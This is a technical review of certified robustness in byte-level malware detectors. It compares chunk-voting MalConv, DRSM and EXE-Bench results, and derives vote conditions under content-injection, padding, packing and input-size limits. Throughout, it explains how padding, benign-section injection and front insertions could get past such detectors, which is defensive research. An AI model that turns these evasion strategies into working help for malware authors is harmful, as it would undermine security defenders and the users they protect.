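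One attack inserts new content between the headers and the first section. GAMMA adds ten sections taken from benign programs, and a third attack extends existing sections to create gaps known as code caves. The combined attack inserts 4,096 bytes after the headers, extends the gaps between sections, adds five benign sections and appends 10,000 bytes. The table shows adversarial accuracy for four versions of MalConv, including a voting version that uses 512-byte chunks. The last column gives the voting version's certified accuracy.

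| Attack | Undefended | Random blanking | Random deletion | Chunk voting | Voting, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.2% | 97.6% | 97.8% | 96.8% | |
| 10,000 bytes in slack space and at the end | 85.0% | 90.0% | 73.8% | 95.8% | 95.4% |
| 1,024 bytes after the headers | 42.0% | 75.0% | 86.6% | 96.8% | 96.8% |
| 4,096 bytes after the headers | 35.6% | 49.2% | 77.2% | 96.6% | 96.6% |
| Ten benign sections | 26.2% | 24.2% | 91.8% | 96.2% | 93.4% |
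| Code caves | 22.2% | 25.2% | 68.6% | 96.0% | 90.4% |
| Combined | 33.0% | 25.0% | 66.0% | 85.2% | 81.6% |

The combined attack evaded the voting detector on 58 of the 484 files it had recognised (12%), and undefended MalConv on 306 of 471 (65%). In each row, the voting detector's certified accuracy is higher than the other three versions' accuracy under attack. The certified figures for insertions use the published vote condition, which can be a few votes too lenient. With 512-byte chunks and several payloads, the condition usually has votes to spare, so the errors in this table are probably small.

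The comparison with the randomized detectors is less fair. Gibert and colleagues blanked out 20% of the bytes in one and deleted 3% in the other, and say the original papers used these settings. But in the malware results covered above, Huang and colleagues deleted at least 95% of the bytes. At 3% deletion, their formula certifies no edits, even if every copy gets the same label, and the same is true of 20% blanking. If the stated settings are correct, the experiment compared chunk voting with detectors that used very little randomization.

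The benefit also depends on the network. With AvastConv and 1,024-byte chunks, accuracy under the combined attack was 79.2% (73.0% certified), compared with 31.2% for the undefended network. With MalConvGCT and 2,048-byte chunks, it was 83.0% (69.6% certified), only slightly above the undefended network's 81.0%.

### Chunk size under attack

Ten injected benign sections left undefended MalConvGCT with an accuracy of 93.8%. The voting version with 2,048-byte chunks did slightly worse, at 93.0%, and both randomized versions did better. Gibert and colleagues then repeated the attack with smaller chunks:

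| MalConvGCT with voting | No attack | Ten benign sections | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512-byte chunks | 95.8% | 94.6% | 92.0% |
| 2,048-byte chunks | 97.0% | 93.0% | 84.4% |

With the smaller chunks, the detector scored 1.2 points lower on unaltered malware, but its certified accuracy was 7.6 points higher. The difference under the actual attack was only 1.6 points, or eight files.

Gibert and colleagues attribute the advantage of smaller chunks to the attacker having to manipulate more of them. This explanation is incomplete because a payload of a given length also fills more of the smaller chunks, and the two effects would cancel out if nothing else changed. The advantage comes mainly from rounding and from the extra vote that the published condition allows for each payload.

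An attack might add ten new sections of 5,120 bytes each to a 102,400-byte program, increasing its length by half. With 512-byte chunks, the original program has 200 votes and each new section counts as 10 + 1 chunks, so the required margin is 110 votes, or 55% of the total. At least 77.5% of the original chunks must then vote correctly. With 2,048-byte chunks, the program has 50 votes and each section counts as 3 + 1 chunks, so the required margin is 40 votes, or 80% of the total. At least 90% of the original chunks must then vote correctly.

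The payloads in the experiment were probably smaller than this for most files. Gibert and colleagues say they allowed injected content up to twice the original file's size, although their printed formula for the limit on each section makes no sense as written. No file can be certified against a payload as long as itself, and 93.4% of the files were certified with voting MalConv, so the payload must have been shorter than the program for at least that share of them.

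### How hard the attacks searched

A budget of ten versions and 50 rounds allows about 500 detector queries per file. *Functionality-preserving Black-box Optimization of Adversarial Windows Malware* (2020), which introduced GAMMA, reports results for 30 and 500 queries, so this is a normal budget for that attack. GAMMA needs few queries because it starts from real benign content and mainly chooses how much of it to insert. In the same paper, injecting random bytes had no effect on the research detectors.

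Finding thousands of suitable individual bytes is much harder. When the genetic algorithm mutates a payload, it changes each byte with 30% probability, so a 10,000-byte payload receives about 3,000 new random bytes. Any useful pattern longer than a few bytes is unlikely to survive. Gibert and colleagues acknowledge that this search is less effective than one based on gradients.

Using gradients seems to make a large difference. Their 10,000-byte attack on slack space and the end of the file lowered undefended MalConv's accuracy from 94.2% to 85.0%, so it evaded detection on about 10% of the files MalConv had recognised. With gradients and a similar payload, Saha and colleagues succeeded on 82.5%. The training data and the files attacked also differed, but this can hardly explain an eightfold gap.

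For GAMMA, the order is reversed. Saha and colleagues succeeded on 24% of files against MalConv, while Gibert and colleagues reduced its accuracy from 94.2% to 26.2%, a success rate of 72%. The DRSM experiment by Saha and colleagues gave the search only the detector's final verdict. Gibert and colleagues gave it the detector's score, which also shows whether an unsuccessful change brought the file closer to evading detection. DRSM's low GAMMA rates therefore come from a version of the attack that was already weak against MalConv, the undefended network.

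The combined attack gives more direct evidence that the search missed evading files. It also uses the gaps between sections, so a thorough search should do roughly as well as the code-cave attack alone. Yet undefended MalConv kept 33.0% accuracy under the combined attack and only 22.2% under the code-cave attack, so at least 54 files evaded it under the code-cave attack but not under the combined one. The gap is larger for undefended MalConvGCT, which kept 81.0% under the combined attack and 62.6% under the code-cave attack. The near-tie between this network and its voting version under the combined attack may therefore largely reflect a poor search.

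Voting can also make an attacker's search harder without making evasion less possible. If the score is the share of malicious votes, as the paper's definition suggests, it stays the same until a chunk changes its label. A payload that lowers one chunk's internal score from 0.99 to 0.51 therefore gives the search no more guidance than one that does nothing. A test designed for voting would use the individual chunk scores to measure how many of the votes the attacker can influence can actually be changed, but neither group reports such a test.

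A low attack success rate is therefore much stronger evidence of robustness when certificates support it. Under the combined attack, the voting version of MalConv kept 85.2% accuracy and had certificates for 81.6% of the files. If those certificates are valid, even a perfect attacker using the same payload sizes and places could evade it on at most 18 more files. DRSM-24 has no such limit when an attacker moves instructions around. The attack succeeded on 1% of files, but a better one might succeed on nearly all of them. DRSM-12 has a partial guarantee against bytes appended to a file. The measured success rate is also 1%, but its certificates cover only about half of the files it classifies correctly.

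Attacks can still show that a claimed guarantee is false. Appending bytes to a file should not change the verdict of MalConv with non-negative final weights from malicious to benign, apart from small effects in the last window, but Saha and colleagues succeeded with this attack on 23.5% of files. A possible cause is the softmax layer they describe at the end of MalConv, which compares one output for each class. An added pattern that raises the benign output can lower the probability of malware even when every weight is non-negative. Gibert and colleagues report this fault in another published copy of the network.

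The chunk-voting results show no such contradiction, as adversarial accuracy is never below certified accuracy. This is only a weak check on the insertion theorem. The theorem's bound can be one vote too low for a single payload, and an attack would reveal this only if it changed almost every vote it could affect in a file that barely qualified for its certificate.

### EXE-Bench and much larger payloads

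*EXE-Bench*, published in July 2026, compares 30 detectors trained on the same 2017 collection of programs. Sixteen of them use voting, and each pairs one of four byte-level networks with one of four ways of dividing a file: chunks of a fixed size, a fixed number of chunks, blocks at random positions, or blocks in order from the start.

The group attacked 5,000 programs that were not packed, using up to 500 queries per attack. The mildest attack overwrites the MS-DOS part, and another inserts content after the headers. GAMMA adds between 5 and 50 benign sections. The group removed the usual penalty on payload size so that GAMMA would inject as many bytes as possible, sometimes several megabytes.

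Each detector's robustness score is the area under its curve of detection rate against the number of changed bytes. The area is scaled so that 1 means full detection up to the largest change in the benchmark.

| Network | Undefended | Fixed chunk size | Fixed number of chunks | Random blocks | Blocks in order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBDNN | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| MalConv | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.12 |
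| AvastConv | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| NGramConv | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.11 |

The overall score averages robustness, accuracy on files from the training period, accuracy on later files, and speed. Decision trees trained on EMBER features came first with 0.86, followed by undefended BBDNN with 0.85. BBDNN came third with fixed-size chunks (0.80) and fourth with a fixed number of chunks (0.75). The other voting detectors scored between 0.56 and 0.69.

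*EXE-Bench* concludes that methods claimed to be robust are "not really effective against content-injection attacks". This is fair for the largest payloads, although voting raised the robustness of two of the four networks. AvastConv's gain is hard to interpret because the undefended network trained badly and was inaccurate even on unaltered files. No version of MalConv, AvastConv or NGramConv scored above 0.2.

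The suggested cause is that GAMMA injects pieces of real benign programs, and a detector that judges small pieces separately correctly labels many of them benign. With enough added content, these benign votes outnumber those from the malware, so the attacker doesn't need to optimise the bytes against the voting detector.

The certificates allow for this. Suppose a 300 KB malicious program gives ten chunks of 32,768 bytes, the example size in *EXE-Bench*, and all ten vote malicious. Even this unanimous vote certifies detection only for payloads under 300,000 bytes. Appending 2 MB of benign content adds 64 chunks, and if 58 of them vote benign, the malware passes by 58 votes to 16 without violating the certificate.

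In the 2024 experiments, payloads were usually shorter than the program and chunks were as small as 512 bytes. With 32,768-byte chunks, many programs have only a few votes. A program of up to 98,304 bytes has at most three chunks, so it cannot be certified against even the smallest patch unless padding adds more chunks. If the benchmark's detectors pad each section to a whole chunk, 50 small injected sections get at least 50 votes. *EXE-Bench* does not mention this padding, and without it the published proof covers appended content but not insertions that move existing bytes.

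The 12 voting detectors that use blocks or a fixed number of chunks have no certificate against these insertions, so their results cannot contradict a proof about fixed-size chunks.

Training also affects how much a certificate covers, because the theorem does not guarantee that the base classifier will produce large vote margins. The benchmark's detectors were trained on older programs than those Gibert and colleagues used, and both their training and their chunk sizes could have led to smaller margins. Certified accuracy would have shown whether the margins were smaller.

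The robustness score gives little weight to the payloads that certificates cover. If the largest change were 5 MB, a detector that caught every file changed by up to 300 KB and none changed by more would score only 0.06. BBDNN may score high because it reads only the first 102,400 bytes of a file, a possibility *EXE-Bench* itself raises. In a longer program, sections added at the end lie outside this range, so the attack can affect the network's output only through the headers. Malware could also hide its harmful content beyond this range.

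Voting did poorly even though it was not attacked directly. A direct attack could only have lowered its scores. The group judged that direct attacks on certifiable detectors would take too much computation, so they tested all of these detectors only with files optimised against other detectors. That reason is hard to follow for chunk voting, since detectors with fixed-size chunks were among the fastest in the benchmark. The group also left out certified accuracy because random deletion would have needed about 4,000 copies of each file, although chunk voting needs no such copies.

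The benchmark also set the other detectors to a false-alarm rate of 1% but kept the voting threshold at one half, on the grounds that changing it might interfere with certification. For chunk voting, it would only change the formula. If a detector flags every file in which at least a share t of the votes is malicious, the verdict survives k added benign chunks as long as

n_m ≥ t × (N + k),

provided that no existing chunk changes. A 20-chunk file with 14 malicious votes withstands 8 added chunks at t = 0.5 and 26 at t = 0.3. A lower threshold would flag more benign programs, and nobody appears to have measured how many.

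## Evasion that the guarantee does not rule out

An attacker can overwrite only a limited number of bytes, because much of a program must stay intact for it to work. Appending has no comparable limit. Mertens notes in *Size Matters for Many Security Controls* that a Windows program still runs after a great many zeros are appended to it. However, the certificate for inserted content never covers a payload as long as the program itself.

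### Payloads as large as the program

Gibert and colleagues tested their detector beyond this point by injecting increasing amounts of benign code. The detection rate fell sharply once the injected code was at least as long as the original file. They call this a key vulnerability of the method.

A short calculation suggests why the fall comes at about 100%. Suppose that a share α of the original chunks vote malicious, that a share γ of the added chunks vote benign, and that the payload is β times as long as the file. If both shares are above one half, the verdict stays malicious as long as

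β ≤ (2α − 1)/(2γ − 1).

If the network is equally accurate on both kinds of content, α equals γ and the limit is β = 1, whether that accuracy is 95% or 70%. The theorem is stricter because it assumes that every added chunk votes benign. A long file with 80% malicious votes is therefore certified only against payloads up to about 60% of its length, although ordinary benign content might not change the verdict until it is about as long as the file.

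Gibert and colleagues reply that their detector at least forces the attacker to inject a substantial payload, whereas a few hundred bytes can easily defeat undefended and randomized detectors. Their attack results roughly support this for undefended MalConv, but the random-deletion version was much more robust to 1,024 inserted bytes, so "easily" seems too strong for that version. It is also unclear how much the larger payload hinders an attacker. No original file in the experiment was longer than 1 MB, so a payload as long as the original file was also at most 1 MB.

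The append attack succeeded 1% of the time in tests by Saha and colleagues, but they appended only 10 KB, or half a percent of DRSM's input, so the result is not evidence about payloads of several hundred kilobytes. If all-zero padding does not vote, a 300 KB program has four votes in DRSM-24. Appending about 400 KB of content would add five more, enough to outvote the program if all five were benign.

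### Inflated malware in circulation

Real attackers add far more than this. *Obfuscated Files or Information* (2020), an entry in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attack techniques, lists 31 groups and malicious programs that pad their files. About a dozen of the descriptions concern files made deliberately large. Comnie appends 64 MB of garbage. Grandoreiro, a banking trojan, carries images in its resource section that bring each file to at least 300 MB. HeartCrypt, a packing service for criminals, can add several hundred megabytes of zeros. One of the newer examples, from a report MITRE consulted in August 2026, is an encrypted copy of the password stealer Vidar inside an inflated file called Setup.exe.

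With 512-byte chunks, Comnie's 64 MB would add 131,072 votes. A 1 MB program has 2,048.

The catalogue gives examples but no frequencies, so it shows that inflation is an established practice but not how common it is. Malware collections may not show how common it is either. MITRE notes that large files are less likely to be collected for analysis and that VirusTotal limits upload size.

Most of these attackers probably padded their files to get past scanners that skip large files, or to change the file's fingerprint, rather than to defeat a voting detector. The effect on a vote depends on how the network labels the filler. If it labels all-zero chunks benign, an attacker can outvote any program by adding enough zeros, with no optimisation. If it labels them malicious, the padding strengthens the correct verdict, but benign programs with long runs of zeros also receive malicious votes.

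A detector could leave all-zero chunks out of the vote. The patch certificate would still hold, because replacing a malicious chunk with zeros removes one vote and adds none, so the margin falls by one instead of two. But the detector would still count votes from chunks of random bytes, images and borrowed code.

Defenders can also treat inflated file size as suspicious. MITRE ATT&CK's *Detection Strategy for Obfuscated Files or Information* (2025) recommends looking for large files with little legitimate content that then start a process, with a size threshold that each defender sets. This should work against files padded with zeros, but it is less promising against CostaBricks, another of MITRE's examples, which contains the entire code of Blink, a legitimate open-source application.

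Pattern-matching rules offer a better defense, at least for known malware. *Demystifying the Role of Rule-based Detection in AI Systems for Windows Malware* (2025) found that malware which triggers YARA rules still triggers the same rules after an attacker injects benign content. Some of the injected content may also trigger other rules. Injected content cannot outvote a rule that matches a pattern anywhere in the file, but someone must first have written a rule that fits the malware.

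### Lowering the voting threshold

The voting detector itself could tolerate larger payloads with a lower threshold t, the share of malicious votes at which it flags a file. The following condition, a new derivation and not a published result, extends the earlier one to an insertion that adds k benign chunks and also switches a existing chunks to benign. The detector still flags the file if

n_m − a ≥ t × (N + k).

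At t = 0.5 this is the 2a + k rule. If every original chunk votes malicious and none of them changes, the largest number of added chunks is

k = N × (1/t − 1),

which equals the original number at t = 0.5 and nine times that number at t = 0.1.

Lowering the threshold causes more false alarms, and the published certificates can be used to estimate roughly how many. To certify a long file against a payload of 80% of its length, about 90% of its chunks must vote correctly. With MalConv and 512-byte chunks, 65% of Gibert and colleagues' test files had such a certificate, so in about 35% of files more than a tenth of the votes were wrong. If benign files are typical of the test set, a threshold of 0.1 would wrongly flag about 35% of them. The other rows below are estimated in the same way, except the first, which uses the ordinary error rate.

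| Threshold t | Largest payload for a unanimous file | Benign files flagged (rough estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 times its length | 4% |
| 0.4 | 1.5 times | 6% |
| 0.3 | 2.3 times | 12% |
| 0.2 | 4 times | 18% |
| 0.1 | 9 times | 35% |

These estimates are very uncertain because the published totals combine malicious and benign files. At t = 0.1, the true figure could be anywhere from almost zero to about two thirds.

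Even that threshold would be too high for the file-size increases seen in practice. A 1 MB program whose chunks are all voted malicious needs a threshold of 1/65, or about 1.5%, once 64 MB of content is added. As an attacker adds more copies of a benign program's content, the share of malicious votes approaches that of the benign program alone, so any t low enough to flag the mixture at every payload size would also flag the benign program.

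The detector can avoid this dilution by flagging any file with at least c malicious votes, whatever its length. The condition becomes n_m − a ≥ c, and the payload's size no longer matters. But longer benign programs are then more likely to reach c. If 1% of benign chunks receive malicious votes, a 10,240-byte program has 0.2 such votes on average and a 1 MB program has about 20. With c = 10, the detector would flag many large benign programs and still miss a 20-chunk malicious file with nine malicious votes.

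Either rule would need a base classifier that labels a chunk malicious only when it is very confident. Huang and colleagues made this kind of adjustment for random deletion, and it greatly increased the certified distance for malware. It is untested for chunk voting, and a stricter base classifier would also give real malware fewer malicious votes.

### False alarms that accuracy and AUC conceal

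Neither paper reports the share of malware detected at a fixed, very low false-alarm rate. Saha and colleagues report accuracy, and Gibert and colleagues also report AUC, which should reflect performance at every threshold.

Their AUC values look odd. On the test set, every detector's AUC is within 0.05 percentage points of its accuracy. Undefended MalConv has 96.96% accuracy and an AUC of 96.91%, and both figures are 96.06% for the voting version with 512-byte chunks. A detector with 96% accuracy on balanced data usually has a noticeably higher AUC. One would expect such close values if the group calculated AUC from the final yes-or-no verdicts instead of the scores. In that case, AUC is just the average of the accuracies on malicious and benign files, and doesn't measure performance at other thresholds.

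If so, the small difference between the two figures reveals something about the errors. Let T be the accuracy on malicious files, B the accuracy on benign files, and π the share of the test set that is malicious. Then

accuracy − AUC = (π − 1/2) × (T − B).

If the test set is 49% malicious, like the whole collection, undefended MalConv wrongly flags between 0.2% and 1.2% of benign files and the voting version between 3.5% and 4.4%, allowing for rounding. These estimates are sensitive to the assumed mix, but they are close to the 0.3% and 4.7% estimated from the 500 attacked files.

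A 4% false-positive rate would be unworkable on most computers. If 100 of 100,000 scanned files are malicious, a detector that catches 96 of them and flags 4% of the rest raises about 4,000 false alarms, and only one alarm in 43 is genuine. *EXE-Bench* calibrates its other detectors to a 1% rate, which would still produce about ten false alarms for every real one.

### Malicious code inside a large benign program

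Attackers sometimes add malicious code to a legitimate program, such as a trusted installer. Suppose the program is 1 MB long and the added code is 20 KB. With 512-byte chunks, there are 2,048 benign chunks and 40 malicious ones. Even if the network labels every chunk correctly, the detector classifies the file as benign by 2,048 votes to 40. This verdict is wrong before anyone has tried to evade the detector, and it is certified, meaning that no single patch of up to 513,024 bytes could make the detector flag the file.

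A benign certificate covers every possible content of the payload, including working malware. If a benign program has a valid certificate against insertions of 10% of its length, the detector is guaranteed to miss malicious code of that size added in the places the certificate covers. The attacker may also have to edit the headers or existing code to make the new code run, but this might change only a few more votes.

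Gibert and colleagues' certified accuracy counts these certificates as successes. With MalConv and 512-byte chunks, they certify 94.94% of test files against a 10% payload. If the test set again has the same mix as the whole collection, malicious files can account for at most 49 percentage points of this, so at least 90% of the benign programs have such a certificate. At a payload of 50%, the share is at least 71%. Part of the apparent robustness is therefore a guarantee that the detector will miss added malware. Reporting separate figures for malicious and benign files would avoid this problem, since only certificates for malicious files protect against evasion.

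A lower threshold would hardly help with the infected installer, because its malicious votes make up less than 2% of the total. But those votes are probably next to each other, and a map of the chunk scores would show them clearly. A detector could flag any file in which some run of w chunks contains at least c malicious votes. Adding any amount of content outside that run would not lower its count, so the file would still be flagged. This rule is untested, and a common library that the network misclassifies as malware would trigger it in every program that uses it.

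Saha and colleagues suggest replacing the plain vote with an additional classification layer to raise accuracy, but they did not try it. Such a layer might learn to recognise a small malicious region, but the existing proof would no longer apply because it depends on each chunk having an equal vote.

### Packed, recompiled and rewritten programs

Gimenez and colleagues note that most methods with guaranteed robustness assume a small change. Chunk voting allows a large change if it is confined to a few chunks. But a packer replaces nearly all of a program's content, and recompiling a program with different settings moves functions and changes the addresses in instructions throughout the code. Once more than half of the original chunks have changed, even a unanimous vote gives no certificate.

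Some malware authors also insert junk code, which is instructions that do nothing useful. MITRE ATT&CK's *Obfuscated Files or Information* (2025), a separate entry on junk code, distinguishes it from padding because junk code is meant to obscure what the program does. Junk code usually lies in the middle of a section, where the certificate's proof does not cover insertions.

A packed file can have its own valid certificate, which covers patches to the packed bytes. The certificate does not cover changes made before packing, because a small edit to the original program can alter most of the compressed output. With encryption, as in the Vidar example, a new key alone changes nearly every encrypted byte.

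The network may also learn little from well-compressed or encrypted data, which look almost random whatever program they came from. The label it gives a chunk of such data depends mainly on whether they were more common in malicious or benign training files. If they were more common in malware, the detector will tend to flag packed legitimate programs; otherwise, it may miss packed malware. Neither Saha and colleagues nor Gibert and colleagues report separate results for packed files, and the robustness scores in *EXE-Bench* do not cover packed malware.

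Salman, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *On the Robustness of Malware Detectors to Adversarial Samples*, argue that changes on this scale are risky for the attacker because obfuscation can itself get a program flagged. Earlier research had found that popular packers make detection more likely. They also trained a model to distinguish original programs from versions rewritten by an automatic tool. They conclude that substantial rewriting leaves a recognisable signature, so an attacker has to keep the changes small.

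This argument is reasonable against a known tool, but it gives no guarantee against a new one. A signature of rewriting also doesn't show that a program is malware, because legitimate developers pack and obfuscate programs to make them smaller or to protect their code. A detector that flags these techniques will flag some legitimate programs.

Salman and colleagues' other result is more useful in practice. They combined MalConv with a classifier based on EMBER features and with ssdeep, which fingerprints stretches of a file and compares them with known files. Programs altered to evade one detector were generally poor at evading the other two, and a majority vote among the three substantially reduced the attacks' success. Each method votes on the whole program, so an attacker has to mislead at least two of them. This approach provides no certificate, and small changes spread throughout a text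 almost always defeat ssdeep.

No published certificate rules out this evasion. *Towards Certified Malware Detection* claims certified robustness against engines that rewrite malware automatically, but its guarantee applies to features and fails for the reasons given earlier.

For malware that someone has rebuilt or newly written, the best available evidence is accuracy on files more recent than the training data. *EXE-Bench* trained its detectors on programs from 2017 or earlier and tested them on a second collection dated from 2019 to April 2022. It reports F1, a score from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed malware and false alarms:

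| Detector | Files from the training period | Later files |
|---|---|---|
| MalConv, undefended | 0.99 | 0.52 |
| MalConv, fixed-size chunks | 0.94 | 0.45 |
| BBDNN, undefended | 0.97 | 0.67 |
| BBDNN, fixed-size chunks | 0.96 | 0.66 |

Voting made little difference to the decline. Part of the decline may be due to the change of collection. The dates are also uncertain because they come from timestamps that malware authors can forge. Still, a drop this large matters more for new malware than any certificate the older files had.

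### Files above the size limit

Gibert and colleagues left out all files over 1 MB. Their approach works at any length, but the certified accuracies apply only to programs up to that size. Larger programs have more votes, so rounding matters less. They may also contain more images, libraries and other data that the network labels poorly. Whether their margins are proportionally larger or smaller is unknown.

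DRSM reads only the first 2 MB of a file, so malicious code that starts beyond that point cannot affect the verdict. A certificate for the first 2 MB would be valid but of little use against such code.

A limit of this kind helps against appended content because the detector ignores everything beyond it. If a detector with a single network reads at most C chunks and a program fills exactly N of them, appended bytes can add at most C − N votes, even if the payload is 300 MB long. A unanimous malicious verdict is therefore safe from any append attack if the program fills at least half of the C chunks.

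Insertions near the front become more dangerous, however, because they push existing content past the limit. Each chunk pushed out removes a malicious vote, and the new chunk that displaced it adds a benign one. If k new chunks go in before the existing content, the margin can fall by

k + max(0, k − (C − N)),

plus two votes for each existing chunk that changes.

A detector with a 2 MB input limit reads at most 4,096 chunks of 512 bytes. If it read the whole file, its verdict on a program with 3,000 malicious chunks could withstand 3,000 added benign ones. With the limit, inserting 2,100 benign chunks after the headers is enough to evade detection, because only 1,996 of the original chunks remain within the input.

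Reading every file in full avoids this but takes time. A 300 MB file has 614,400 512-byte chunks. Voting with MalConv took 0.054 seconds per file on Gibert and colleagues' processor. If their average test file was about 300 KB, a 300 MB file would take nearly a minute.

According to Mertens, most security products do not process files above a certain size for this reason. MITRE's catalogue records that APT29, a hacking group, used large files to get past these limits. If a product skips a file and then lets it run, an attacker can evade detection by adding zeros until the file exceeds the limit, however large the vote margin would have been.
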